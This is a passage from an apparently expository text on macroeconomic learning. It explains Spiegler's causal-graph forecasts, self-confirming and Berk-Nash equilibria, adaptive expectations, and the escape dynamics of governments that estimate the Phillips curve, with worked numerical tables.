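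Adding arrows to a causal graph can make systematic bias possible as well as rule it out. Someone who thinks that nothing causes inflation always forecasts average inflation, and so is right on average. If that person adds arrows into inflation from the bank's action and from output (a → π ← y), their inflation forecasts can be systematically biased, though they still always forecast average output. Adding a link between the action and output rules out the bias again.

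The theorem implies that people can be systematically biased only if their graph contains arrows whose direction can be tested. If a graph links every pair of direct causes of the same variable, each of its arrows points the other way in some equivalent graph, so no data on these variables can show that the arrow's direction is wrong.

Data can contradict both a → y → π and a → π ← y. The reversed chain a ← y ← π has the same testable implication as the first graph, so evidence against the first graph would count against the missing direct link between a and π, whichever direction the chain runs. The second graph implies that the action a and output y are unrelated, which no chain or fork with the same links implies.

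### A bank that randomizes

Spiegler shows how a bank could exploit that graph in an economy with two actions. Inflation is low (0) or high (1). Action 0 always produces low inflation, and action 1 produces high inflation with probability q. The public sees the action before it forecasts. Output is y = π − e + η, where the noise η is close to zero. The bank wants to maximize average output.

With correct forecasts, the public would expect 0 after action 0 and q after action 1, and output would average zero whatever the bank did. Now let the public believe a → π ← y, let q be 0.8, and let the bank choose its action by tossing a coin. In equilibrium, the public expects only 0.4 after action 1. A hundred typical periods look like this, leaving out the noise:

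| Bank's action | Periods | Inflation | Forecast | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Inflation averages 0.4 and the forecast averages 0.2, so output averages 0.2.

The public gets its forecast of 0.4 from this same record. It knows that after action 1, output of 0.6 goes with high inflation and output of −0.4 with low inflation. Output near 0 hardly ever follows action 1, but when it does, inflation has almost certainly been low and η unusually large, because 0 is closer to −0.4 than to 0.6. The public should weight these three cases by how often they follow action 1, which is 80, 20 and almost 0 percent of the time. But because it thinks output is unrelated to the action, it uses their frequencies in the whole record, which are 40, 10 and 50 percent. Only the first case involves high inflation, so it forecasts 0.4.

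After action 0, the public correctly lowers its forecast to zero. After action 1, it forecasts average inflation, as if it had not seen the action, and that average already includes the periods with action 0. In an early draft of the article, Spiegler calls this double counting.

If the bank chooses its action by tossing a coin, the public expects q/2 instead of q after action 1, for any q. The bank takes action 1 half the time, so average output rises by q/4.

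The bank has to randomize because the public mistakenly forecasts output after action 1 using the overall distribution of output instead of the distribution that follows action 1. If the bank always took action 1, the two distributions would be the same and the forecast would be correct. Periods without action 1 contribute nothing to output directly, but their data distort the public's forecast for periods with action 1.

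In the linear economy of the earlier sections, this same graph did no harm when only surprises mattered, because correct forecasts made output independent of the bank's action. Here, the public's belief that output is unrelated to policy would be false even if its forecasts were correct. If the public expected 0.8 after action 1, output would average zero after either action, but it would always be zero after action 0 and either 0.2 or −0.8 after action 1.

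### A second forecast that also fits

The forecast of 0.4 is not the only one that confirms itself. Suppose the public expects 0.9 after action 1. Output is then 0.1 when inflation turns out high and −0.9 when it turns out low. Output near 0 is now closer to the high-inflation level, so the public associates it with high inflation. Adding up the frequencies gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is the forecast it started with. The public now overestimates inflation, and output averages −0.05. (A third solution, near 0.5, would not survive a small disturbance.)

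The calculation above shows that the bank faces a choice among several possible forecasts in this example, though Spiegler writes in a footnote that it does not. The bank can't count on getting the better one, because the result depends on how the public was forecasting at the start. If the public began with the correct forecast of 0.8 and fitted its graph to the resulting data, its forecast would move to 0.9 and the policy would backfire. If it began by ignoring the bank and always forecasting 0.4, its next fit would give 0 after action 0 and 0.4 after action 1, which is the equilibrium the bank wants.

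Both equilibria also depend on observations that nobody would have in practice. If η has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the forecast is 0.4, output near 0 after action 1 and low inflation requires a shock of eight standard deviations. A public with a realistic amount of data would have to guess what such output meant, and the size and even the direction of its bias would depend on the guess. With more noise, the public would see such output more often, but the bias would be smaller. As the standard deviation of η grows, output becomes uninformative about inflation and the public's forecast approaches the correct q.

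### The temptation to inflate every time

Even in the equilibrium it prefers, the bank would find the policy hard to keep up. When the forecast after action 1 is 0.4, average output is 0.4 if the bank takes action 1 and zero if it takes action 0. In any single period, the bank would therefore rather take action 1 than toss the coin.

Giving in changes the data from which the public forms its forecasts. The table shows the stable equilibria for different policies, still with q = 0.8:

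| Share of periods with action 1 | Lower forecast after action 1 | Average output | Higher forecast after action 1 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 75% | None | – | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 100% | None | – | 0.80 | 0 |

Once the bank takes action 1 in more than five eighths of periods, the lower forecast is no longer an equilibrium. The public then overestimates inflation, unless the bank always takes action 1, in which case the forecast is correct and the gain is zero.

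This inconsistency has a different source from the one in Kydland and Prescott's game, since the public here sees every action before forecasting. The bank is tempted to deviate because the policy requires it to give up output in half of all periods to produce a misleading record.

In Spiegler's main version of the example, the bank's payoff is y − wπ, where w is the bank's dislike of inflation, a weight between 0 and 1 that changes from period to period. The public doesn't see w when it forecasts, but it has past data on it. The public's graph is more sophisticated than before because it allows w to influence both the bank's action and output, but it still has no direct link between the action and output.

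In the equilibrium that favors the bank, the best policy is to take action 1 with probability (1 − w)/2. The bank has to randomize even for a given w, since otherwise w would account for the whole relation between its action and output, and the public's forecasts would be correct. Average output is

q · (1 − average of w²) / 4.

The published proposition omits the factor q, though the proof includes it. The proposition also states the formula for each w separately, but the formula holds only as an average over w. For example, let q be 0.8 and let w be 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. The bank takes action 1 in 40 percent of periods when w is 0.2 and 20 percent when w is 0.6. The public expects 0.27 after action 1, and output averages 0.16. Without the factor q, the formula would give 0.20.

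### Why normal variables prevent the bias

Spiegler proves that if all the variables are jointly normal, every causal graph gives forecasts that are right on average, including graphs with unlinked common effects. This result doesn't cover the two-action economy, because a variable with only two possible values can't be normally distributed.

The reason is the same as in the linear economy. With normal variables, each factor in the person's fitted model is a linear regression, so the forecast of x after seeing s has the form

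average of x + b · (s − average of s).

A wrong graph can make b too large, too small or of the wrong sign. But s minus its average is zero on average, so the errors average to zero whatever b is.

For the graph a → π ← y, it's possible to see more exactly what normality rules out. After action a, the public's forecast error is

Σ [P(y) − P(y | a)] · E(π | a, y), summing over y.

If E(π | a, y) is the sum of one term that depends on a and another on y, these errors average to zero over the bank's actions, because the average of P(y | a) is P(y). The linear economy meets this condition because a point of output changes the public's inflation estimate by the same amount after every action. The two-action economy does not, because output determines inflation after action 1 but is irrelevant to it after action 0.

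The bank's policy therefore does not have to be normally distributed. Spiegler shows in a June 2016 draft that when inflation is a + ε and both noise terms are normal, this public's forecasts are right on average for any policy. In that economy, a bank would gain nothing by tossing a coin to choose between two inflation targets.

This is reassuring only to the extent that a linear model with normal noise describes the economy well. Economists often assume such a model because it is easy to solve, but here the assumption rules out systematic bias from the start.

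### What protects the Phillips curve from exploitation

Lucas, and Sargent and Wallace, assumed rational expectations to derive the claim that policy cannot exploit the Phillips curve, and both sides of the debate that followed treated that assumption as crucial. Spiegler's results suggest that the assumption was stronger than necessary. As Ambuehl and colleagues put it, the claim holds under a much broader class of causal models. Evidence that people misunderstand the economy is therefore not enough to show that a central bank can raise output by surprising them.

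Where the bias does exist, it is limited in Spiegler's worked examples. The bank's gain of q/4 is always less than a quarter of the gap between high and low inflation. In another example, a firm's product is good (1) or bad (0) with equal probability, and the firm can pay for a better review. Consumers know that payment improves reviews but think it is unrelated to quality. If payment costs almost nothing, the firm does best to pay for about half of its reviews when the product is bad and none when it is good. This raises its average reputation from 0.5 to only about 0.56.

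The theorem is narrower than the old claim in some ways, however. It assumes that people forecast from a single observation. Suppose that inflation is high only when policy is loose and oil prices are rising, and that each of these happens independently half the time. The public has this backwards and thinks that high inflation causes loose policy and rising oil prices. No variable in its graph has two unlinked causes, so its forecasts would be right on average if it watched only policy or only oil prices. But if it watches both, and sees loose policy and rising oil prices together, it puts the chance of high inflation at 75 percent when high inflation is certain. It correctly expects low inflation otherwise, so on average it puts the chance of high inflation at about 19 percent, when the true figure is 25 percent. Professional forecasters watch many variables, so this exception could matter.

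The theorem also applies only after the public has fitted its graph to data from the current policy. In the linear economy with λ = 1/2, a bank that raised its average inflation target would gain from unexpected inflation until the public refitted its graph to data from the new policy.

The protection depends on the Phillips curve as well as on the forecasts. If forecasts are right on average, average output is (1 − λ) times average inflation. With λ = 1/2, permanent inflation of 2 percent raises output by one point without fooling anybody, so rational expectations would not prevent it. The Econlib entry likewise notes that the classical result covers only policies that work entirely through forecast errors.

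Forecasts that are right on average do not guarantee low inflation either. In the June 2016 draft, Spiegler considers a public that believes a → y ← π, so it forecasts average inflation in every period even though it can see the bank's action. The bank then faces the same temptation as in Kydland and Prescott's game. If it cannot commit, it may end up with high inflation and no extra output.

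## Comparison with rational expectations and other equilibrium concepts

A government may keep a false belief because it never tries the policy that would refute it, or because its model cannot represent the truth, in which case trying more policies may not help. Rational expectations exclude both kinds of error. Game theorists reserve the term self-confirming equilibrium for beliefs that are wrong only about what nobody tries. Macroeconomists sometimes use it for misspecified models too, as Esponda and Pouzo point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016).

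### Errors about policies nobody tries

Fudenberg and Levine (2009) apply their concept to macroeconomics in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. They call a false belief a "superstition". A self-confirming equilibrium allows superstitions only about points that play never reaches, whereas Nash equilibrium allows none.

In their simplest inflation example, a policymaker chooses high or low inflation, and the public responds with high or low unemployment. The policymaker gets a payoff of 2 for low unemployment plus 1 for low inflation. The public would choose low unemployment in either case, so low inflation would bring the policymaker 3. But a policymaker who thinks that low inflation causes high unemployment expects only 1 from it, so chooses high inflation and gets 2. (The article gives this payoff as 1, but its numbers add up to 2.) The superstition survives because the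 policymaker never chooses low inflation and so never sees that unemployment would stay low.

The same outcome is a Nash equilibrium if the public really would respond to low inflation in a way that causes high unemployment. That would be odd, since the public would be hurting itself. In the self-confirming equilibrium, the policymaker only has to fear such a response. A policymaker who knew what the public wanted could work out the true response without trying low inflation.

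Some laboratory evidence indicates that errors of this kind are expensive. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lose money by knowingly rejecting ungenerous offers, but that proposers lose three to five times as much because they do not know how responders would react to other offers.

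### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a peasant who can eat seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A ruler can take 1 unit of the harvest as a low tax or all 4 as a high tax. The ruler has committed to charging the high tax only in wartime, and war breaks out half the time, after planting. The peasant plants because planting yields 1.5 units on average after tax, more than the 1 from eating the seed corn.

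An econometrician correctly finds from the records that the low tax raises 1 unit and the high tax raises 4, and so recommends the high tax every year. The peasant then starts eating the seed, and the ruler's average revenue falls from 2.5 to zero.

A ruler who adopts a bad policy in the mistaken belief that it is good will find out, because the policy produces data that show the mistake. A ruler who wrongly thinks that a good policy is bad gets no such evidence, because the policy is not in force.

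Accidental experiments may not help either. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition, though the investor's share is larger under monopoly. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. Observed welfare is therefore zero without a monopoly and at least 3 with one. If both countries ended their monopolies at the same time, the investor would stay and welfare would be 4 in each. Small inflation surprises mislead Sargent's classical government in much the same way.

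Fudenberg and Levine also simulate a policymaker who has a familiar policy worth 0 and a new one of unknown value. Each trial of the new policy yields +1 or −1. The policymaker updates by Bayes' rule and takes into account that a trial provides information. The last two columns show the share of time spent on the better policy, with later periods discounted:

| New policy's true average | Initial estimate | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
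|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An overoptimistic policymaker (the top two rows) always learns, but only after some periods of poor results. An impatient, overpessimistic policymaker never tries the new policy. A patient, mildly pessimistic policymaker tries it and does better than the overoptimistic one, because here the informative policy is also the good one. With an initial estimate of −0.5, even a patient policymaker never tries it.

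### Self-confirming policies

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, work out what a central bank can learn about the Phillips curve from a steady policy. In the notation used here, their economy is

U = u₀ − κπ + da + η,

with π = a + ε as before. The number d is the amount by which a point of planned inflation raises unemployment, for instance because the public comes to expect it. Unemployment averages u₀ when planned inflation is zero, and each planned point lowers it by κ − d. In a natural-rate economy d equals κ, so planned inflation has no effect on unemployment. If d is zero, the bank can use the whole trade-off.

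Inflation surprises reveal κ, whatever the policy. Average unemployment reveals u₀ − (κ − d)a, but it doesn't reveal u₀ and d separately, so a bank that never changes a can believe in many combinations of the two. Suppose that the natural-rate model is true, with κ = 1 and U* = 5. Each row of this table is a self-confirming equilibrium:

| Bank's belief about d | Inflation it chooses | Unemployment it expects at zero inflation | Avoidable loss |
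|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The last row is Sargent's classical government. Battigalli and colleagues call this government Keynesian because it believes there is a trade-off it can exploit. Their use of the term is unrelated to the Keynesian direction of fit.

Even a bank that is not certain of one model, and gives equal probability to the natural-rate model and a model with a full trade-off, can settle at 2.5 percent inflation. At that policy both models predict average unemployment of 5 percent, so the data never move the probabilities away from one half.

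The opposite mistake can also confirm itself. Suppose that d is really zero and u₀ is 5, but the bank believes in the natural rate. It sets zero inflation, sees unemployment of 5 percent and finds nothing to correct, though inflation of 2.5 percent would have brought unemployment down to 2.5. Low inflation is therefore not proof that a central bank has the right model. (Battigalli and colleagues say that a bank with this mistake loses as much as one that wrongly believes in a full trade-off. Their general formula gives 12.5 for the former and 25 for the latter.)

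They also prove that if one self-confirming policy reveals everything that another does, the first is at least as good. A policymaker using the first policy knows what the other would yield, and would switch if that were better. The theorem can't rank the policies in the table, because each reveals a different combination of u₀ and d. Data from any two of them would identify both numbers, provided the public was aware of the change.

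### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Battigalli and colleagues assume that the policymaker considers the true model possible. Esponda and Pouzo allow the true model to lie outside the set of models an agent considers, each of which gives the probabilities of every action's outcomes. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and believes only in the models in its set that best fit the data everyone's actions generate.

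The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the probability under the model, the divergence is

K = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)), summing over x.

K is zero if the model's probabilities are all correct, and positive otherwise. Esponda and Pouzo compute it for each action and weight each result by how often the agent takes that action, so errors about untried actions get no weight.

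They use this measure because Bayesian learning favors the model that minimizes it. After t observations, the odds between two models change by a factor of roughly e raised to t times the difference in their K. The probability of the more distant model therefore shrinks toward zero, even if both models are wrong. Berk (1966) studied this process for data that the learner does not influence. When the noise is normal with a known variance, the closest model is the one least squares would select.

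Berk-Nash equilibrium includes Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases. If each agent's set of models contains the true one, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in the game theorists' sense, and it is also a Nash equilibrium when the data show what every action would lead to, including actions nobody has tried. If the models are misspecified, it may be neither.

Their example of a monopolist shows how an error can persist however much the monopolist experiments. The monopolist has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price is more profitable. The monopolist believes demand is a straight line with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through the actual average sales at the two prices has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, which the monopolist rules out.

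If the monopolist always charges 2, the closest permitted line predicts sales of 10 at the high price. That would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist raises the price. But data from the high price alone make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36:

| Price | Actual sales | Believed sales | Actual revenue | Believed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
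| 2 | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

The monopolist keeps charging both prices and is wrong about both. Average revenue over all periods is 66.7, exactly as expected, so the accounts don't reveal the error. The monopolist could detect it by looking at sales in the high-price periods.

### Where the earlier models belong

Esponda and Pouzo count the classical government's equation, U = c − sπ + noise, as correctly specified even though it leaves out expectations, because it coincides with the true Phillips curve when the public's forecast is fixed. In their version of the game, the government and the public move at the same time, so the forecast can't respond to a change of policy, and the government is right even about policies it doesn't try. If the public can learn of the change before forecasting, the government's belief about untried policies becomes false.

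Sargent's Keynesian government, by contrast, is wrong about data it constantly observes, as its failed unemployment forecasts showed. The closest equation of the form U = c − sπ + noise is the classical one, so 10 percent inflation is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium for a government that believes in such an equation.

Spiegler's personal equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the agent considers every distribution q compatible with their causal graph. Any such q is the product of each variable's conditional probability given its direct causes. The logarithm in the Kullback-Leibler divergence K turns this product into a sum, so K can be minimised one variable at a time. Each part is smallest when the conditional probability equals the true one, so the closest distribution is p_G, the belief given by the factorization formula. Spiegler also assumes that agents make rare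 mistakes, which give them some data on every action. Berk-Nash equilibrium does not require this, so agents may hold any belief about untried actions that their model allows.

For the dieter who takes the supplement half the time, K is 0.13, so her model fits poorly. If she gave the true graph any positive probability, a hundred periods of data would typically shift the odds in its favor by a factor of nearly half a million. She keeps the chain supplement → symptom → disease because she considers only models of that form, and none of the others fits better.

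Esponda and Pouzo's framework also covers the two buyers described earlier, one who expects average quality at any price and one who judges quality from past purchases. Economists had studied the resulting equilibria under separate names, "fully cursed" and "naive behavioral."

### Restricted-perceptions equilibrium

Macroeconomists have another concept, restricted-perceptions equilibrium, for people who forecast with too few variables. In this equilibrium, which Branch and Evans (2006) trace to a 2001 book by Evans and Honkapohja, people's forecasts are the best they can make within their limited model, given data that the forecasts themselves influence. Branch and Evans note that professional forecasters limit the number of variables and lags because they have too little data to estimate more coefficients, so people who behave like econometricians will misspecify their models too.

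In the linear case, *Statistical sunspots* (2022) describes the coefficients as a least-squares projection of the true process onto the variables people use. Forecast errors are then uncorrelated with those variables, though they may be correlated with variables people leave out.

Spiegler's sluggish forecasters do not meet this condition, because their forecast errors rise with the bank's action, which they observe and use. Their model fits the joint behavior of policy, output and inflation better than any other model of its kind, but it is not necessarily the best for predicting inflation from policy. A public that overlooked the bank's action and always forecast average inflation would be in a restricted-perceptions equilibrium.

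### Can a wrong model do better than rational expectations?

If an agent's beliefs affect nobody else's behavior, correct beliefs can't hurt her, though she may do just as well with wrong ones. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive tax but thinks the marginal rate is the same at every income. If income shocks are normally distributed, the slope of the line she fits to her tax bills equals the average marginal rate she faces, so she works the optimal amount. If she instead thought tax was proportional to income, she would mistake the average rate for the marginal one and work too much.

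When other people respond to the agent's beliefs, a wrong model can be an advantage. Sargent's book contains a case that QuantEcon reproduces. The government now knows the true Phillips curve, and the public has the wrong model. The public uses adaptive expectations, which means that it corrects its forecast by a fraction C of its latest error:

next period's e = e + C(π − e).

The government knows this rule and minimises the sum of U² + π² over all future periods, weighting each period δ times as much as the one before.

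To find average inflation, start from a steady rate π and consider raising it slightly for one period. The lower unemployment is worth κU* per point and the higher inflation costs π. (Both figures leave out a common factor of 2.) A government that takes expectations as given stops at π = κU*, the Nash rate. But here the extra inflation also raises the public's forecast by C next period, C(1 − C) the period after, and so on, and each increase raises unemployment. The discounted cost is κU* · δC / (1 − δ + δC). Subtracting this from the immediate gain gives

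π = κU* · (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δC).

With κU* = 5, δ = 0.97 and C = 0.067, the later unemployment cancels 3.43 of the immediate gain of 5, and average inflation is 1.57 percent. Unemployment still averages 5. Because the public learns from past inflation, each burst of inflation raises unemployment later, which restrains the government partly as a commitment would. Rational forecasters in the Nash equilibrium expect the government's usual policy, so a chance rise in inflation doesn't change their forecasts.

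The public believes that inflation has a lasting component, of which a fraction ρ survives from one period to the next, and it chooses C to minimize its squared forecast errors. The perceived root, ρ, is set at 0.995. True inflation fluctuates around a constant average, but the public's model has no constant. QuantEcon's *Optimal Misspecified Beliefs* explains that a root close to one can imitate a constant, because inflation that fades very slowly stays near its previous level.

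The imitation is not quite perfect because, with a root of ρ = 0.995, the model implies that inflation always drifts slowly back to zero. Its forecasts are therefore too low by a fraction (1 − ρ)/C of average inflation, which is about 7 percent, or 0.12 points. A larger C shrinks this shortfall but makes the forecasts follow chance movements more closely. These two effects balance at C = 0.067, given the inflation that the government chooses in response.

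The resulting forecast errors are only about 1.6 percent larger than the unavoidable ones. By the measure used in the dieter example, a hundred periods of data would typically shift the odds toward the true model by a factor of about 5. A person who alone discovered the true model would forecast slightly better and have no effect on inflation. Each person therefore has a small reason to correct the error, but the public as a whole benefits from it, because inflation would return to 5 percent if everyone discovered the true model.

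The benefit depends heavily on the perceived root, however:

| Perceived root ρ | C | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.092 | 1.26 |
| 0.995 | 0.067 | 1.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 2.47 |
| 0.9995 | 0.022 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

As the root approaches one, the shortfall disappears, and the public no longer has a reason to follow recent inflation. The best forecast then averages over an ever longer past, so C falls to zero. Current inflation no longer affects later forecasts, and the government again loses nothing by treating those forecasts as given.

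A serious weakness of the example is that the public in effect tunes its rule with one model and forecasts with another, and the good outcome depends on the small difference between them. The rule it uses is the correct one for a root of exactly 1, and the root of 0.995 enters only when the public chooses C. The example does show that a wrong model can do better than rational expectations when the government can't commit, but it is much weaker evidence that a real public would get such a good outcome.

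Average inflation also depends on the size of the inflation surprises. The figures above assume a standard deviation of 1 point; with 0.3 points, average inflation would be 1.07 percent. A more patient government also inflates less, as long as the perceived root ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.995, raising the discount factor δ from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers average inflation from 1.57 to 0.90 percent. At ρ = 1, average inflation is 5 percent for every δ below 1.

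## Whether learning reaches the equilibrium and stays there

In the equilibria described so far, people have already fitted their models to unlimited data. A real government starts with a limited record. It re-estimates its equation as new figures arrive and adjusts its policy each time, so the record soon mixes data from many policies. When Sargent's two governments learn this way, the Keynesian government stays close to its equilibrium of 10 percent inflation, while the classical government often leaves its equilibrium of 5 percent and spends long periods near zero.

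### Decreasing and constant gain

A government does not have to rerun its whole regression every period. Under recursive least squares, it corrects its previous estimate using only the latest forecast error. For a simple average, the rule is

new average = old average + gain × (new observation − old average).

The gain is the weight on new information. If the gain is 1/n after n observations, the rule gives the ordinary average, which weights every observation equally. When the government estimates a regression, it forecasts unemployment from its current equation, then shifts the coefficients in proportion to the gain and the forecast error. The shift also depends on how much inflation has varied in the past. If inflation has hardly moved, one unusual figure can change the estimated slope a great deal.

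With a constant gain, older data gradually lose influence. At a gain of 0.02, an observation loses 2 percent of its remaining weight each period, and half of its original weight in about 34 periods. The public's adaptive expectations in the previous section also had a constant gain, the fraction C. Discounting old data makes sense for a government that suspects the Phillips curve shifts over time, but the estimates then never settle completely.

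Sargent's government, whatever its gain, chooses policy as if its current estimates would last forever, although it will revise them next period. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* calls this "anticipated utility", David Kreps's term. Such a government never varies inflation just to learn from the result.

### E-stability

Suppose the classical government believes U = c − sπ. It sets a = sc/(1 + s²), and if it kept to that policy, a regression on the resulting data would give a slope of κ and an intercept of U* + κa. Now let the government's beliefs move steadily toward the estimates that they generate:

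rate of change of s = κ − s

rate of change of c = (U* + κa) − c.

An equilibrium is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if beliefs that follow these differential equations return to it after any small disturbance. Near the equilibrium, a disturbance is a sum of parts, each of which grows or shrinks at a constant proportional rate. These rates are the eigenvalues of the system, and the equilibrium is E-stable if they are all negative.

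With κ = 1 and U* = 5, the slope has an eigenvalue of −1. Once s equals 1, the government sets a = c/2, so c changes at the rate 5 − c/2 = −0.5(c − 10). For example, a government that estimates an intercept of 12 sets inflation at 6, and the data then give an intercept of 11, which halves the error.

The Keynesian government fits π = d − tU and sets a = d/(1 + t²). With equal variances, t = 1/2 and a = 0.8d, so the data give an intercept of 0.8d + 2.5. If d is one point above its equilibrium value of 12.5, the new estimate is 0.8 points too high. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

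Both equilibria are E-stable, but the Keynesian government should approach its own more slowly. With a gain of 1/n, a disturbance with eigenvalue r shrinks in proportion to n to the power r. To halve the distance from equilibrium, the classical government needs 4 times as much data and the Keynesian government 32 times as much. (Spiegler's forecasters, whose refitted rule converged to 2/3, have an eigenvalue of −0.75 in that example.)

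### Why the classical government drifts away

QuantEcon simulates 500 histories of 20,000 periods for each government. Every history starts at the equilibrium, with initial beliefs weighted as heavily as 100 observations, and the gain decreases so that all data count equally. At the end, the classical government's inflation target is more than one point away from 5 in 85 percent of the histories, while the Keynesian government's target is always within one point of 10. The Keynesian target's deviations from 10 shrink roughly as n^−0.17, close to the exponent of −0.2 that E-stability predicts.

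The classical government does worse because its own changes of policy enter its regression. Chance errors in its estimates make it alter the inflation target a little. The public anticipates the new target, so inflation varies more but its covariance with unemployment does not change. As in the earlier regression that left out expectations, this shrinks the estimated trade-off, which is now

s = κσ²_ε / (σ²_ε + var(a)),

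where var(a) is the variance of the target over the government's record. In the simulation, surprises have a standard deviation of only 0.3, so small changes of target have a large effect. If the record contains different targets in equal shares, and enough data to ignore sampling error, the results are:

| Targets in the record | Variance of the target | Estimated trade-off s | Target the government chooses next |
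|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 and 4.4 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 2.94 |
| 5, 4.4 and 2.94 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

After the target falls by 0.6 points, the government thinks that inflation lowers unemployment half as much as it did before. Inflation now seems less worthwhile, so the government cuts its target to 2.94. Inflation then changes again without a matching change in unemployment, and the estimate falls further. An accidental rise in the target from 5 to 5.6 has almost the same effect. The estimated trade-off is again one half, and the government chooses a target of 3.06.

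None of this contradicts E-stability, which concerns disturbances small enough for the differential equations to be nearly linear. Near the equilibrium, var(a) depends on the square of the target's movements, so it drops out of the linear approximation. But that approximation holds only when var(a) is small compared with σ²_ε, which is just 0.09 here.

The Keynesian regression is immune because it has inflation on the left-hand side. A change of target that the public anticipates affects neither the variance of unemployment nor its covariance with inflation, so the slope stays the same. If the Keynesian government's record contains targets of 10 and 9.4 in equal shares, t is still one half. Only the intercept changes, and the government next chooses 9.76, a step back toward 10. The Keynesian regression therefore keeps the government at its equilibrium, which is also the one with higher inflation.

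With a decreasing gain, the classical government eventually returns to 5 percent, but an early departure can last a very long time because the old data become a smaller part of the record without ever dropping out of it. If the target was 5 for the first 300 periods and zero for the next 9,700, its variance over the whole record is still 0.73, so the estimated trade-off is 0.11 and the government chooses inflation of about 0.5 percent.

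The length of the initial record matters too. In another QuantEcon simulation, the classical government starts with beliefs given the weight of 5,000 observations, and inflation stays near 5 for all 1,000 periods.

### Escapes under constant gain

A government that discounts old data keeps leaving the equilibrium. Cho and colleagues call these departures escapes and study them in a model whose only equilibrium is the classical one.

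As the gain shrinks toward zero, the path of beliefs approaches the solution of a differential equation that Cho and colleagues call the mean dynamics. This equation tracks the coefficients and the government's estimate of how much inflation varies, and its solutions converge to the self-confirming equilibrium from any starting point. With any fixed gain, however, an unusual run of shocks can push beliefs far from the equilibrium. For bounded shocks, Cho and colleagues prove that the average wait for an escape grows roughly like e raised to S/gain, where the constant S measures how unlikely the required shocks are. They also prove that as the gain shrinks, almost all escapes end at the same point, which is the end of the dominant escape path, the one that requires the least improbable shocks.

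To find out what those shocks look like, they let the surprise ε and the noise η each take two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. The most likely escape comes from a run of periods in which ε and η have the same sign. With κ = 1 the two then cancel in the Phillips curve, so inflation moves up and down while unemployment stays at exactly 5. Inflation therefore seems to the government to have no effect on unemployment.

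A QuantEcon lecture on work by Cho and colleagues compares this run of same-sign shocks with one in which the two shocks always have opposite signs and inflation appears twice as effective as it is. At a gain of 0.02, same-sign shocks would move beliefs most of the way to the Ramsey outcome in about 17 periods, while opposite-sign shocks would take about 430 periods to move them equally far toward higher inflation.

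The difference arises because the unusual shocks only have to start the escape. While inflation stays near 5 percent, the government's record varies very little, so the first observations at a lower rate strongly influence the fitted line. The lecture shows this by starting the government with beliefs that imply inflation of 3.1 percent and removing all random shocks. If the record still reflects the steady policy of 5 percent, inflation first falls to 1.7 percent and later climbs back to 5. If the record already contains the variation that goes with the new beliefs, inflation rises from the start. Cho and colleagues find that the mean dynamics pull beliefs back when they are very close to the equilibrium, but push them toward the Ramsey outcome once they have moved a little way along the escape path.

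The escape stops when the estimated trade-off is about zero and the government sees no reason to inflate. Its new belief is also wrong, since it implies that even surprise inflation leaves unemployment unchanged. Cho and colleagues say the government has discovered "too strong a version of the natural rate hypothesis". Inflation then stays steady near zero, and the older data lose influence on the government's estimates. Most of the remaining variation in inflation again comes from surprises, which do move unemployment, so the government rediscovers the short-run trade-off and inflation slowly climbs back toward 5.

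### How often escapes happen

The theorem on waiting times makes escapes sound rare, but it describes the limit of very small gains. The same lecture measures how long it takes for inflation to average below 1 percent over 20 periods, starting from the equilibrium. It also simulates a government that adds two past values of both inflation and unemployment to its regression:

| Gain | Median wait, current inflation only | Median wait, with past values |
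|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 121 | 52 |
| 0.005 | 286 | 102 |
| 0.002 | 948 | 200 |

For the simpler regression, Cho and colleagues calculate that S is about 0.0005. At a gain of 0.02, the exponential factor is only 1.03, so it barely changes the wait for an escape. The factor becomes important only at gains around 0.0002. The theory predicts the direction of escapes much better than their timing. In 400 simulated histories at each of six gains between 0.005 and 0.1, every escape ends with an inflation target below 1 percent.

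In a run of 20,000 periods at a gain of 0.02, the target averages 2.5 percent and is above 4 percent in only a tenth of the periods. The self-confirming equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to the targets this government usually sets, even though it is the model's only equilibrium and is E-stable.

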